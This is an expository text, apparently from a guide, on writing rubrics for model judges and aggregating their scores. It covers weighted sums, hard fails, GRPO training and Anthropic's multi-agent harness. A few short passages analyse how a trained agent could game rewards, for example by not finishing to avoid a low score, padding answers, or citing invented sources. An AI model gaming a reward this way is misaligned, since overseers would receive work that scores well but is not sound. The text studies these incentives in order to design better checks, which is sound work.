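Some criteria describe faults that the work should avoid rather than what it should contain. HealthBench gives negative points for faults, and Sharma and colleagues do the same for errors, irrelevant material and verbosity. A grader can then penalise a report for including something harmful as well as for leaving something out.

Negative criteria make it easy to confuse whether a yes should raise or lower the score. Gunjal and colleagues published two examples, each with a weight of −1. The one for the bicarbonate question applies if the answer "does not mention" the risks of overcorrection, so a yes indicates a fault. The one for a chemistry question requires that the answer "must not incorrectly assume" something, so a yes means the answer avoided the fault. The two criteria therefore need weights with opposite signs. In training, Gunjal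 and colleagues gave all such criteria a positive weight because they considered the wording positive. The chemistry criterion would then work as intended, but the bicarbonate one, read literally, would reward an answer for leaving out the risks.

Dropping the negative criteria left the trained model's HealthBench score unchanged at 37.2 per cent. Gunjal and colleagues think language models have trouble anticipating the mistakes that matter. Inconsistent wording may be another reason. A rubric writer can keep the wording consistent by always describing the fault itself, such as "the report cites a document that does not exist", and giving it a negative weight.

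### Describing the score levels

A graded criterion needs a description of each level, not just the single boundary that a yes-or-no criterion needs. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which presents a family of language models, uses a written description for every score from 1 to 5. It switched some criteria to yes or no after finding that five levels were too fine for even human experts to apply accurately.

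In *Autorubric*, Rao and Callison-Burch (2026) tested a model judge on 100 artificial chatbot conversations with known labels. On factual accuracy, a yes-or-no criterion, the judge was right 87 per cent of the time. On four graded criteria, such as helpfulness and naturalness, it chose the exact level only 38 to 58 per cent of the time, though it was within one level in 85 to 93 per cent of cases. They warn against concluding that yes-or-no criteria are generally more reliable, since the test contained only one, and accuracy may be easier to judge than naturalness.

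Sharma and colleagues made a more direct comparison by merging "partially satisfied" with "not satisfied" in the same verdicts. Agreement between model judges and people rose from about 0.55 to about 0.73 on a scale from 0 to 1, and they concluded that partial credit adds ambiguity without helping to tell reports apart. The improvement is partly automatic. If all verdicts were equally common, a judge that guessed at random would score 0.33 with three levels and 0.5 with two. The levels did not affect the ranking of the three research agents, whose scores in November 2025 were as follows:

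| Research agent | Three levels | Yes or no |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 67.7% | 61.5% |
| OpenAI | 66.4% | 59.7% |
| Perplexity | 56.6% | 48.7% |

Scores used for ranking need less detail than scores used for revision, because an agent revising its work has to tell a near miss from a complete failure. A yes-or-no score works better when something is either present or absent, and a score with several levels is worth using when the writer can say what separates them. To score whether the recommendation follows from the evidence, the council could use three levels: the report's comparison supports the recommendation, supports it only with an assumption the report doesn't state, or contradicts it.

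Criteria can also have unordered categories, such as "too short", "about right" and "too long". Rao and Callison-Burch's judge detected 70 per cent of the responses that were too short but only 14 per cent of those that were too long. A model judge may therefore miss padding that a program would catch by counting words.

### Marking what is essential and setting weights

Gunjal and colleagues had the rubric-writing model assign each criterion to one of four classes. An answer that doesn't meet an Essential criterion is invalid. Important criteria strongly affect quality, Optional ones are welcome extras, and Pitfalls are common mistakes. In the medical rubrics, about 31 per cent of the criteria were Essential, 34 per cent Important, 22 per cent Optional and 13 per cent Pitfalls. The version of their method that sums weighted criteria uses weights of 1.0 for Essential, 0.7 for Important, 0.3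 for Optional and 0.9 for Pitfalls.

Sharma and colleagues call a criterion mandatory if its weight is 4 or 5, whether positive or negative. They describe a response that fails to meet a positive mandatory criterion as fundamentally flawed.

In both systems, however, the label only increases a criterion's weight. An answer can miss an Essential criterion, which by definition makes it invalid, and still get a respectable score from the rest of the rubric. Loye and colleagues are stricter. They make some criteria non-negotiable, and an agent that violates one gets a penalty score for the whole dimension.

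Including enough criteria may matter more than choosing exact weights. When Gunjal and colleagues trained a model only on Essential criteria, it scored 34.9 per cent on HealthBench, compared with 37.2 per cent for the full rubric. When they kept all the criteria but removed the importance labels, the score was 38.8 per cent. They consider this 1.6-point difference from the full rubric minimal, so it doesn't show that labels do harm. But the result gives little reason to debate whether a criterion should have a weight of 3 or 4.

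The number of criteria also acts as a weight. Raghavendra and colleagues asked for four to eight criteria on the scope of a change and three to six on whether it meets the request. If the individual weights are similar, a change can gain more points for its scope than for meeting the request. If a council writes six criteria for clarity and two for accuracy, clarity counts three times as much as accuracy unless the council gives each dimension its own weight.

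### What the judge receives and returns

Sharma and colleagues' judge receives the full text of a report and one criterion, including the criterion's title, dimension and weight. The instructions tell it to rely only on what the report explicitly contains. It returns a verdict, a score, a numerical confidence rating, an explanation, quotations from the report as evidence, and a list of anything missing. Including the weight is questionable, because whether a report meets a criterion doesn't depend on how important the criterion is, and a judge given a weight of 5 might become stricter or more lenient.

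Raghavendra and colleagues' judge receives the problem description, the code change and the rubric, and returns only a 0 or 1 for each criterion. The judge doesn't see the agent's notes or steps, because earlier research had found that an agent's written reasoning can sway a judge. In one version of their method, Gunjal and colleagues gave the judge the whole rubric and had it return a single rating from 1 to 10. This produced their best results overall, but the rating doesn't show which criteria the answer failed.

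Rao and Callison-Burch require a reason with every verdict and allow the judge to answer "cannot assess". Without that option, a judge that couldn't open a cited document would have to guess whether it supports the claim. The reasons let people inspect a verdict they doubt, but Rao and Callison-Burch caution that a language model may construct its explanation after the fact, so a convincing reason doesn't prove the verdict is right.

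#### One call per criterion or one for the whole list

A developer can send the judge one criterion at a time or the whole list in a single call. One argument for separate calls is the halo effect found in research on human raters, where a good impression of one quality raises their marks for others. For this reason, *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses separate calls for its main results.

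*RubricEval* (2026), a benchmark of how well judges apply individual criteria, found that judges were more accurate when they assessed each criterion in a separate call, and suggests that a judge given the whole list is more likely to miss an item. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) found that judging all the criteria together reduced accuracy in seven of eight settings. Judging them together made a small judge, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, more likely to mark a criterion as met, whether or not it was, and a criterion's position in the list affected the verdict. The effects were smaller for a larger judge, GPT-OSS-20B.

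Separate calls cost more because the judge has to read the work again each time. Gemini's research reports averaged about 7,500 words, and an average rubric in Sharma and colleagues' benchmark has 26 criteria, so one report requires about 26 readings. A council can afford this for one report, but it is harder to afford in training, where a judge may score millions of answers. Raghavendra and colleagues wrote each rubric for about 25 cents and graded each code change for about a third of a cent. They also had GPT-5 judge 100 criteria five times each, and 98 received the same verdict every time. For criteria written by the weaker Qwen3-32B, the figure was 91. Consistent verdicts can still be wrong, but the result suggests that a judge's verdicts vary less when the criteria are clear.

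Clear criteria also reduce the need for an expensive judge. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026) used language models to mark exam answers and found that small models with a rubric gave the same scores as the most expensive ones. Without the rubric, scores rose and the models agreed less with each other. This evidence applies only partly to the bus report, because those rubrics depended almost entirely on the official answer, and the council's question has none.

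### Trying the rubric on known work

Before using a rubric, its writer should test it on work that people have already assessed. Gunjal and colleagues took 3,027 health answers that clinicians had approved and had a language model make a worse version of each, for example by removing a safety warning or replacing specific advice with generalities. They then checked whether judge models scored the approved version higher. Models of every size did so more often with a rubric than without one, and the smaller models improved most.

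*RubricRAG* (2026) also used physicians' answers as the good examples. For the bad examples, a language model answered the same questions while following criteria from unrelated questions. These answers are probably easier to reject than answers that lack only a single warning, so a rubric that passes this test might still miss subtle faults.

A low score for good work can reveal flaws in the rubric. Raghavendra and colleagues scored the human-written solutions to their programming tasks. These solutions all pass the tests, and project maintainers had accepted them, yet they averaged only 0.82 out of 1 on Claude Sonnet 4.5's rubrics and 0.67 on Qwen3-32B's. Most of the flaws were in the file change dimension, where the criteria were too specific about where the edits should go.

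The opposite problem is a criterion that every answer passes. *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling* suggests that a model should fail about half of the items in its rubric. That target suits training and benchmarks, which depend on differences between answers, but essential requirements should stay in the rubric even if nearly every report meets them.

The most practical trial is whether the scores help someone choose better work. Raghavendra and colleagues had two smaller models write 16 candidate changes for each problem, chose the candidate with the highest rubric score, and checked it against the benchmark's tests:

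| How the candidate was chosen | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-Coder-30B-A3B |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 22.6% | 39.6% |
| By a judge's estimate of correctness, with no rubric | 37.1% | 50.2% |
| By rubric score | 40.6% | 54.2% |
| By the benchmark's own tests | 51.4% | 65.6% |

For Qwen3-32B, the rubric achieved about 63 per cent of the possible improvement over a random choice, compared with 50 per cent for the judge alone. These figures don't show how well the rubric identifies code that a maintainer would want, because SWE-bench Verified has defective tests and doesn't measure whether code is easy to maintain.

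If a trial exposes a disagreement, the writer can revise the criterion or give the judge marked examples. Rao and Callison-Burch gave a judge of students' chemistry answers five examples with the correct verdicts, balanced so that it wouldn't learn to favour one verdict. Its accuracy rose from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent. The examples corrected 54 of its 819 verdicts but made 32 others wrong, so the writer should recheck the whole set after every change.

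### A rubric for the bus report

Applied to the council's request, these steps could produce four dimensions with two criteria each:

| Dimension | First criterion | Second criterion |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | Each price and running cost matches the source the report cites for it | Each total follows from the figures in the report |
| Reasoning | The report compares diesel and electric buses over the same number of years | The recommendation follows from the comparison |
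| Coverage | The report includes the cost of charging equipment | The report considers whether electric buses can complete the council's longest daily routes |
| Clarity | The first page states the recommendation | The main text has no more than 6,000 words |

A program can check the word limit. Councillors could read a main text of that length in about half an hour, but the average Gemini report in Sharma and colleagues' study would exceed the limit. The judge needs the cited sources to check the prices, and it should report how many match, because a plain "no" would treat one wrong price out of 60 the same as 60 wrong prices. A general rubric for reports would probably leave out the criterion on routes because it is specific to this council.

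Under the rubric, the report also fails outright if it cites an invented source or doesn't answer the council's question. A councillor who discovers an invented source has reason to distrust every other citation, and a report without an answer hasn't done the task, however good its figures are.

Both conditions need clear boundaries so that they don't duplicate the criteria or penalize honest work. An invented source is a document that doesn't exist. If the document exists but gives a different price, the report loses marks for accuracy instead. A broken link doesn't prove that a source was invented, so the judge should search for the document by title and author before deciding.

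A report that recommends replacing 20 buses now and the rest in 2030 answers the question, although the council asked about all 40. A report that recommends waiting also answers it, if it explains what information is missing and what the council should do to get it. A balanced list of advantages and disadvantages with no recommendation doesn't answer the question, so it gets the hard fail. A report that puts its recommendation on page 18 avoids the hard fail but fails the first clarity criterion.

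## Combining the scores with weighted sums, thresholds and hard fails

Suppose two agents answer the council's request, and a judge marks each report out of 10 on the four dimensions of the council's rubric. Report A is sound but leaves out some things the council would have liked to know. Report B is polished but padded with every topic that might matter, and one of its sources doesn't exist.

| | Accuracy | Reasoning | Coverage | Clarity |
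|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weight | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Report A | 7 | 7 | 6 | 7 |
| Report B | 5 | 6 | 10 | 9 |

The winning report depends on the aggregation rule. In the formulas below, s₁ to s₄ are the four marks in the order above, and w₁ to w₄ are their weights.

| Rule | Formula | Report A | Report B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum | w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + w₃s₃ + w₄s₄ | 6.8 | 7.1 |
| Weighted geometric mean | s₁^(w₁) × s₂^(w₂) × s₃^(w₃) × s₄^(w₄) | 6.79 | 6.82 |
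| Minimum | the lowest of the four marks | 6 | 5 |
| Accuracy threshold of 6 | the weighted sum if s₁ is at least 6, otherwise 0 | 6.8 | 0 |
| Hard fail for an invented source | the weighted sum × h, where h is 0 if a source is invented and 1 if not | 6.8 | 0 |

### How each rule treats a weak dimension

The weights in a sum determine how many points on one dimension make up for a point lost on another. With weights of 0.3 and 0.2, one point of accuracy is worth one and a half points of coverage. Report B loses 0.9 to Report A on accuracy and reasoning and gains 1.2 on coverage and clarity, so it wins by 0.3. The council could put more weight on accuracy and reasoning, and Report A would win once those two shared more than two-thirds of the total weight. But Report B could still make up for its weaknesses with higher scores elsewhere. If accuracy and reasoning had weights of 0.35 each and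 the other two 0.15 each, Report A would lead by 0.15, and Report B could draw level by raising its clarity score from 9 to 10.

For a rubric of yes-or-no criteria, the usual weighted sum adds the weights of the requirements the work meets, subtracts the weights of the faults it contains, and divides the result by the total of the positive weights. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026), a study of how aggregation affects training, gives this formula and limits the score to between 0 and 1. Once the score reaches 0, further faults don't lower it.

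Meeting other criteria can also compensate for missing one that the rubric labels indispensable. Under the weights Gunjal and colleagues used, an answer that misses one Essential criterion (1.0) makes up the loss by meeting one more Important criterion (0.7) and one more Optional criterion (0.3).

The geometric mean penalizes weaknesses more heavily than the weighted sum does. One more point on a dimension raises the total by roughly the dimension's weight times the total score, divided by the dimension's current mark, so a point adds more where the work is weak. For Report B, a point of accuracy adds about three times as much as a point of coverage, compared with one and a half times under the weighted sum. The United Nations adopted a geometric mean for its Human Development Index in 2010 so that high income would no longer fully offset poor health or schooling.

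The geometric mean still lets high marks make up for much of a low one. Report B keeps a tiny lead and would lose it only if its accuracy mark fell below about 4.9. A mark of 0 on any dimension makes the whole product 0 and so acts as a hard fail, but a judge whose scale starts at 1 can't give a 0. With an accuracy mark of 1, Report B would still get 4.2 from the geometric mean and 5.9 from the weighted sum.

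When the overall score is the minimum of the dimension scores, an agent can raise it only by improving its weakest dimension. This rule ignores the weights, and it gives a report with four marks of 6 the same score as one with a 6 and three 10s. It also lets the judge's random errors pull the score down. Suppose a report deserves 7 on all four dimensions, and the judge is equally likely to give it 6, 7 or 8 on each, independently of the others. Its weighted sum will average 7, but its minimum will average only about 6.2, because the lowest mark is usually one the judge set too low.

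A threshold is a minimum score on a dimension. High scores on other dimensions can't make up for a score below the threshold, but they can make up for a weak score that reaches it. The council can set a threshold for each dimension and give a report its weighted sum only if it reaches all of them. An agent then has a strong reason to reach each threshold but no special reason to exceed it. If the agent behind Report B raised the report's accuracy score from 5 to 6, the report would pass the threshold with a total of 7.4 and beat Report A by more than before.

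A hard fail can also depend on a specific condition, such as an invented source, which need not correspond to a low mark. With several conditions, the total is the weighted sum × h₁ × h₂ × …, so a single h of 0 makes the total 0. *CARE* (2026), a method for revising rubrics during training, defines its veto this way. A deduction is much weaker because higher marks elsewhere can offset it. If an invented source took one point off, Report B would have 6.1, but raising its reasoning from 6 to 10 would add 1.2. After a hard fail, no improvement in other marks can raise the total above 0.

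The difference between a hard fail and a one-point deduction matters most when the judge often misses the fault. Under the hard fail, Report B's expected score is 7.1 times the chance that the judge misses the invented source. That is lower than Report A's 6.8 if the judge catches more than about 4 per cent of such sources. With a one-point deduction, Report B's expected score is lower than Report A's only if the judge catches more than 30 per cent.

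### Groups of criteria and overall scores

The rules so far combine marks for whole dimensions. The council can also apply an all-or-nothing rule within a dimension, by putting its criteria in a group that counts only if the report meets them all. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* builds its own method on such groups. Let q be 1 for a criterion the work meets and 0 for one it doesn't. (For a criterion that describes a fault, q is 1 when the fault is absent.) The formulas are:

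- Group score: g = q₁ × q₂ × … × qₙ, over the n criteria in the group
- Total: (W₁g₁ + W₂g₂ + … + W_K g_K) ÷ (W₁ + W₂ + … + W_K), over K groups, where each W is the sum of the weights of the criteria in that group

In the council's rubric, the accuracy group would require each price to match its source and each total to follow from the figures. A report with correct prices and a wrong total would get nothing for accuracy, but it could still get full credit for clarity because the formula adds the groups together. Grouping therefore reduces the number of items that can make up for each other from eight criteria to four dimensions, though a strong dimension can still make up for a weak one.

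The method also adds a failure clause to each group, a sentence naming something that voids the group whatever else the work contains. The clause can rule out faults that the group's criteria don't mention, such as burying an urgent warning under pages of other advice, which few rubric writers think to forbid.

The last option is to leave the aggregation to the judge, which reads the report and the whole rubric and returns one number. Gunjal and colleagues call this implicit aggregation, as opposed to the explicit aggregation of a weighted sum. The judge might give a report with an invented source a low score however good its coverage, even if the rubric contains no hard fail. It might also give Report B a higher score because of its polish. No formula shows how much another point of coverage would raise the score, so the council could find out how the judge trades one criterion against another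 only by having it score many altered copies of the same report.

### Why a sum rewards cheap items

An agent in training writes many answers, each with some chance of meeting each criterion. To see what a scoring rule encourages, one can calculate how much the average score rises when the agent becomes slightly more likely to meet one criterion.

If an answer meets criterion i with probability pᵢ, and the weights wᵢ add up to 1, the average score under a weighted sum is w₁p₁ + w₂p₂ + … + wₙpₙ. A small increase in pᵢ raises the average score by wᵢ times that increase, no matter how hard the criterion is or whether the answer meets any of the others. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* gives a medical example, in which a correct decision about how urgently a patient needs care can add the same amount to the score as a reminder to drink water. The reminder is very easy to include, but the model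 may lack the clinical reasoning needed for the decision.

Suppose an output scores 1 if it meets every criterion and 0 otherwise, and the agent meets each criterion i independently with probability pᵢ. The average score is then p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ. Raising one criterion's probability increases this average at a rate equal to the product of the other probabilities, so the increase is large only if the agent is likely to meet all the other criteria.

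Suppose the council weights three criteria equally. The agent already states its recommendation on the first page 90 per cent of the time and keeps to the word limit 90 per cent of the time, but its recommendation follows from its comparison only 20 per cent of the time.

| Criterion | Chance of meeting it | Pay under the sum | Pay in the group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation on the first page | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
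| Within the word limit | 0.9 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 |
| Recommendation follows from the comparison | 0.2 | 1/3 | 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 |

Under the sum, improving any criterion by ten percentage points adds about 0.033 to the average score. In the group, the same improvement adds 0.018 for either easy criterion and 0.081 for the hard one, four and a half times as much.

This doesn't guarantee that the agent will learn to reason. If better reasoning is ten times as hard to learn as writing a tidy first page, the first page still earns more reward for the effort. The calculation also assumes the criteria are independent, but an agent that can make a sound comparison will probably do better on related criteria too. If all three criteria were hard, with a chance of 0.2 each, meeting any one of them would add only 0.04 to the expected reward, so an agent early in training would have little incentive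 to improve. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* describes its derivation as an argument about the objective, not a proof of what training will do, and tests the prediction separately.

### Hard fails in working training systems

Several training systems combine a weighted sum with some form of hard fail. Their overall results are good, but it is difficult to tell how much the hard fail contributed.

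#### A mask for essential criteria

Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, trained a model to answer questions about images. Each question has a rubric of essential and additional criteria. A weighted sum of all the criteria gives the basic score, which the system then multiplies by a "mask" of 0 or 1. The mask is 0 in two cases:

- the answer scores below 0.5 on any essential criterion
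- the answer scores at least 0.5 but less than 1 on two or more essential criteria

An answer can therefore keep its score if it is only partly right about one essential point, but not about two. Additional criteria can raise the score only if the answer passes this mask. A second mask sets the score to 0 for answers that repeat themselves endlessly or mix languages, and answers over the length limit also get 0.

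Before applying the mask, Yu and colleagues rescale the scores on each criterion within the group of answers to the same question. When the task is to copy text from an image, for example, an answer with one mistake and an answer with ten can both score above 0.9, a difference too small to be much use in training. They stretch the scores to run from 0.5 to 1 if every answer reaches a threshold, from 0 to 0.5 if none exceeds it, and from 0 to 1 if the group is mixed. With a threshold of 0.5, scores of 0.90, 0.95 and 0.99 would become 0.5, 0.78 and 1. The separate ranges prevent the best answer in a group of failures from getting full marks.

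However, the mask uses the rescaled scores, so whether an answer fails can depend on the other answers in its group. If three answers score 0.4, 0.6 and 1.0 on an essential criterion, rescaling turns these into 0, 0.33 and 1. With the same threshold, the second answer now fails, although its original score was above 0.5. In a group with scores of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, the best answer becomes 0.5 and counts as partly right. This affects only finely graded criteria, because rescaling doesn't change a judge's marks of 0, 0.5 or 1.

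The model's average score on 15 benchmarks rose from 73.5 before training to 78.2 in the best of three training runs, each on a different collection of questions. A comparison method that rewarded only a correct final answer scored 0.8 to 1.7 points lower when trained on the same collections. Besides the mask, the full system has partial credit, rescaling, program checks and a specially trained judge. In further tests, Yu and colleagues let the judge see the image, let it see the correct answer, or removed the program checks, and counted how often bad answers received undeserved credit. None of these tests removed the mask, so its share of the gain is unknown.

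#### Vetoes and diminishing returns

The reward for Rubicon-Preview, an openly available language model, combined a veto with a saturation rule. The veto cancels the reward from all other dimensions when a response fails on a critical one. The saturation rule gives each further improvement on an already strong dimension less reward than the one before.

Saturation alone could decide which report the council chooses. If every point above 7 counted half, Report B's coverage would fall from 10 to 8.5 and its clarity from 9 to 8, lowering its weighted sum to 6.6. Report A has no mark above 7, so it would keep its 6.8 and win. Saturation reduces the reward for padding without adding a cutoff that an honest report might accidentally fail, but a report with an invented source could still score well.

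*Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) reports that Rubicon-Preview did better than the model its developers started from on several benchmarks of open-ended writing, especially Arena-Hard, but worse on IFEval and IFBench, which test whether a model follows precise instructions. These differences reflect everything in the training, including the choice of data, so the gains can't be attributed to the veto or the losses to the saturation rule.

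In *V-Rubrics*, Tian, Li and colleagues (2026) also use a veto to train a model that interprets images. A weighted sum of criteria gives partial credit, but if the judge confirms a listed pitfall, such as describing an object that isn't in the picture, the answer loses both this credit and the reward for a correct final answer. They word every pitfall as something to avoid, so a score of 1 always means the answer did well, which prevents the confusion over signs in Gunjal and colleagues' negative criteria. Their main ablation (a test that changes one part of a system to see its effect) compares rewarding criteria separately with rewarding them through a single score, and doesn't test the veto.

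#### A penalty for one dimension

*RUBAS*, Loye and colleagues' system for training agents to use tools safely, scores each of four dimensions from −1 to 1 and takes a weighted average, so the penalty for violating a non-negotiable criterion lowers the score on only one dimension.

The penalty's effect on the total score depends on the weights, which vary with the type of request. For a harmful request, the choice of tools has a weight of 3, the inputs to the tools 0.5, the final response 2.5, and helpfulness 0. For a harmless request, the first three have weights of 0.5 each and helpfulness has 3. Suppose the penalty is −1, the lowest ordinary score, and an agent breaks a strict rule about tools but does everything else perfectly. Its total would be 0 on a harmful request, the midpoint of the scale, and about 0.78 out of 1 on a harmless one. Breaking a rule that is non-negotiable within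 its dimension can therefore lower the total score fairly little.

*RUBAS* also gives a fixed score of −0.5 to an attempt that runs out of space before it finishes. Because a finished attempt can score as low as −1, an agent that expects to score below −0.5 would do better by not finishing. Loye and colleagues don't report that any agent learned to do this, but to remove the incentive, the score for a hard fail should be no higher than the lowest score available without one.

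On Qwen3-8B, the training reduced the average risk score over four safety benchmarks from 52.7 to 15.9 per cent, while the model's score for using tools correctly fell from 83.7 to 79.5. One ablation compared fixed weights with weights that a language model chose for each task and found little difference. Another removed one dimension at a time. Removing the dimension for the final response lowered the safety score by 12 points. Removing the one for tool inputs raised safety by 6.2 points but lowered correct tool use by 3.8. These results show that the choice of dimensions matters, but they don't isolate the effect of the penalty.

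### What hard fails cost

#### Cliff edges

With a hard fail, a small difference in the work can make a large difference in the score. If the accuracy threshold is 6, a report just below it gets 0 overall, while a report just above it might get 7. If the judge's marks vary by a point from one reading to the next, chance will decide whether many of the reports near the threshold pass.

The council could make the accuracy threshold less harsh by capping the total instead of voiding it. A report below the threshold would get its weighted sum or 4, whichever is lower. Report B would then score 4, well below Report A but above a worse report whose weighted sum was only 2. Yu and colleagues soften their rule differently, by tolerating one partly met essential criterion. A cap makes less sense for invented sources, because the council wants any report containing one to lose its whole score.

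#### Less to learn from

GRPO trains a model on how far each answer's score is from its group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If eight drafts of the bus report each cite an invented source and have weighted sums between 4 and 7, training on those sums would favor the better drafts. If an invented source is a hard fail, all eight would score 0, and the model would learn nothing from them.

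This happens more often when the criteria are harder to meet. In the example with chances of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2, an answer meets all three criteria about 16 per cent of the time. If the eight answers are independent, all of them will fail in about 24 per cent of groups. If all three chances are 0.2, this rises to about 94 per cent. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* observed a similar loss when it required answers to meet every criterion in a medical rubric, because about two-thirds of the groups of answers received identical scores.

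When only one answer passes, the hard fail also stops the graded rubric from affecting that training step. If seven of eight answers get 0, training reinforces the eighth by the same amount whether it scored 4 or 9, because the scores are divided by their standard deviation.

A weighted sum loses information too. *RuACT (2026)* trained Qwen3-4B on medical questions and found that the criterion was out of reach in about 25 per cent of question-criterion pairs, and that the answers already met it in another 36 per cent. In both cases, the criterion adds the same amount to every answer's score, so subtracting the average removes its effect, whatever its weight. The other criteria in the sum still distinguish the answers, but if an unreachable criterion is a hard fail, every answer fails and those differences disappear as well.

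A model may be able to meet a criterion that it rarely meets in training. When *RuACT* stated such criteria in the prompt, an untrained Qwen3-4B met them 91 per cent of the time, up from 1 per cent. The method uses answers written with this help to teach the model. Yu and colleagues dealt with the opposite problem, questions that the model already passes on every attempt. They kept a question only if at least one of the original model's eight attempts got no credit on an essential criterion, which left 9,551 of 38,870 questions in one collection. This filter didn't remove questions that every attempt failed.

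Loye and colleagues' comparisons suggest that training with a coarse reward can fail badly. One of their alternatives to *RUBAS* multiplied a few yes-or-no checks together, so failing any one gave a reward of zero. For a sensitive but legitimate request, for example, the agent had to finish, use at least one tool, and use only safe tools. This reward worked fairly well on the Qwen models, but GLM-4.7-Flash repeated itself or failed to call tools after training with it, and two more attempts gave the same result. Training with *RUBAS* didn't cause these failures. The coarse reward also checked fewer things, so its all-or-nothing form may not be the only cause.

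#### Failing good work

Each required check adds another chance that the judge will reject good work by mistake. Suppose a report meets ten requirements, and the judge wrongly fails each one 3 per cent of the time, independently of the others. The chance that the report passes all ten is 0.97¹⁰, or about 74 per cent, so the judge would reject about a quarter of the reports that deserve to pass. To pass 95 per cent of them, it would have to wrongly fail each requirement only about 0.5 per cent of the time. A weighted sum is less sensitive to these mistakes, because with ten equally weighted criteria, one wrong verdict lowers the score by a tenth.

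Yu and colleagues' trained judge was correct on 95.0 per cent of individual criteria, but its errors accumulated across each rubric. It got every criterion right for only 87.3 per cent of answers, even though each rubric had about three criteria. Some of the errors were undeserved passes, so these figures don't directly measure how often the judge wrongly failed an answer.

When a fault is rare, even a judge with a low error rate can also be wrong about many of the reports it flags. If 5 per cent of reports contain an invented source, and the judge flags 90 per cent of those and 3 per cent of the rest, then about 39 per cent of the flagged reports will have no invented source, because reports without one are so much more common.

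The simplest way for the council to reduce these errors is to have fewer hard fails. It can also have the judge check each requirement three times and take the majority verdict. If the readings were independent, this would cut a 3 per cent error rate to under 0.3 per cent, and about 97 per cent of good reports would pass all ten requirements. But repetition helps only with random errors, because a misleading criterion will mislead the judge in the same way each time. Better checks can reduce both random and repeated errors. Loye and colleagues use programs to check every type of criterion except whether the agent refused a request. When a trustworthy reference answer is available, Yu and colleagues have the rubric writer confirm that it meets every essential criterion, and treat any failure as a flaw in the rubric.

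### Lessons from examinations and decision analysis

Examiners have long faced the same choices. In compensatory scoring, a candidate passes on the total, so a strong paper can make up for a weak one. In conjunctive scoring, the candidate must pass every part. The British driving test combines the two. A learner can make up to 15 minor faults and still pass, but a single serious or dangerous fault means failure. Many universities soften conjunctive rules by letting good results in other subjects make up for a narrow fail, but not for a bad one.

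Decision analysts use weighted sums widely, on the condition that the value of an improvement on one dimension doesn't depend on the level of the others. The bus report doesn't meet this condition, because the value of extra coverage depends on accuracy. A section on battery types is useful to the council if its figures are right, but it makes the report worse if they come from an invented source, so it shouldn't earn the usual points for coverage in that case.

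They also say a dimension's weight should reflect how much the council would value a move from the worst mark it is likely to see to the best, and they warn against basing it on the dimension's general importance. If reports usually score between 6 and 8 on clarity and between 2 and 9 on accuracy, then with the council's weights clarity can change the total by at most 0.4 points and accuracy by at most 2.1.

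For the bus report, the council could keep its weighted sum and its two hard fails (for an invented source and for not answering the question) and add an accuracy threshold of 6. A second reader would check any report with an accuracy mark of 5 or 6. The council should keep the four marks on record beside the total. Otherwise, Report B's 0 would look the same as that of a report that got everything wrong, though Report B might only need one source replaced and the figures that relied on it corrected.

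## Using the scores to steer an agent while it works

The council can return Report B to the agent with the judge's marks and comments, have the agent replace the invented source, and grade the new draft. A developer can also automate this exchange, as Nowicki and Bhat did for their research brief.

In March 2026 Anthropic published *Harness design for long-running application development* (Rajasekaran, 2026), an unusually detailed account of such a loop by one of the company's developers. Rajasekaran tried to get Claude to design attractive web pages, and then to build complete applications, with no human help along the way. A harness is the software around a language model that runs its tools and controls what it works on next.

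### Four marks for a web page

Without special instructions, Claude tended to design safe, predictable pages that worked but looked unremarkable. Rajasekaran thought a grader could not answer "Is this design beautiful?" consistently, but could check a page against written principles, and so wrote four dimensions:

| Dimension | What the grader looks for |
|---|---|
| Design quality | Colours, lettering, layout and images form a coherent whole with a distinct mood |
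| Originality | The page shows deliberate choices; unmodified templates and typical AI patterns, such as purple gradients over white cards, fail |
| Craft | Spacing is consistent, colours go together, and the contrast and lettering are sound |
| Functionality | Users can understand the page, find the main actions and complete tasks without guessing |

Design quality and originality counted for more than craft and functionality, because Claude already did well on the last two but often produced bland designs.

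Rajasekaran calibrated the grader by giving it examples with detailed score breakdowns. This brought its scores closer to Rajasekaran's preferences and reduced their drift from one round to the next. The grader therefore reflects one person's taste, so a designer who likes plain pages would need different examples.

In each round, the building agent wrote a page. The grader opened it in a browser, moved around it, took screenshots, scored each dimension and wrote a critique. The builder then had to either refine its design, if the scores were improving, or start again with a different style. Rajasekaran ran 5 to 15 rounds for each page, which took up to four hours. Scores rose and then levelled off, with room left for improvement.

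One request was for a Dutch art museum's website. By the ninth round, the builder had a polished page with a dark background, much as Rajasekaran expected. In the tenth, it discarded the page and built a three-dimensional room with a chequered floor, pictures on the walls, and doorways to other galleries. Rajasekaran's colleagues Prabaker and Wilson (2026) report in *How to Build Agents That Run for Hours (Without Losing the Plot)* that agents were surprisingly willing to abandon a lot of work when their scores stopped improving. A builder told only "fail" after every round would have had no trend to base that choice on.

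Some of the improvement didn't depend on feedback. Both agents had the criteria from the start, and even their first pages were noticeably better than pages made without the criteria. The council could get this benefit with almost no extra work by including its rubric in the request.

The wording of the criteria also had effects Rajasekaran hadn't intended. The phrase "the best designs are museum quality" made the pages converge on a particular look. The designs tended to become more complicated with each round. Later versions were usually better, but Rajasekaran regularly preferred one from the middle of a run over the last one.

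### A contract and four thresholds

To build complete applications, Rajasekaran used three agents. A planner expanded a request of one to four sentences into a full description of the product. It left out detailed technical decisions, because a mistake in the plan would have carried over into everything built from it. A builder then worked in sprints, adding one feature at a time, and a grader checked each sprint.

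Before writing any code for a stage, the builder proposed what it would make and how to test it. The grader reviewed the proposal, and the two exchanged files until they agreed on a contract that defined "done". In the example below, the contract for the stage covering the game's level editor had 27 criteria. The agents themselves turned broad dimensions into checkable criteria as they worked.

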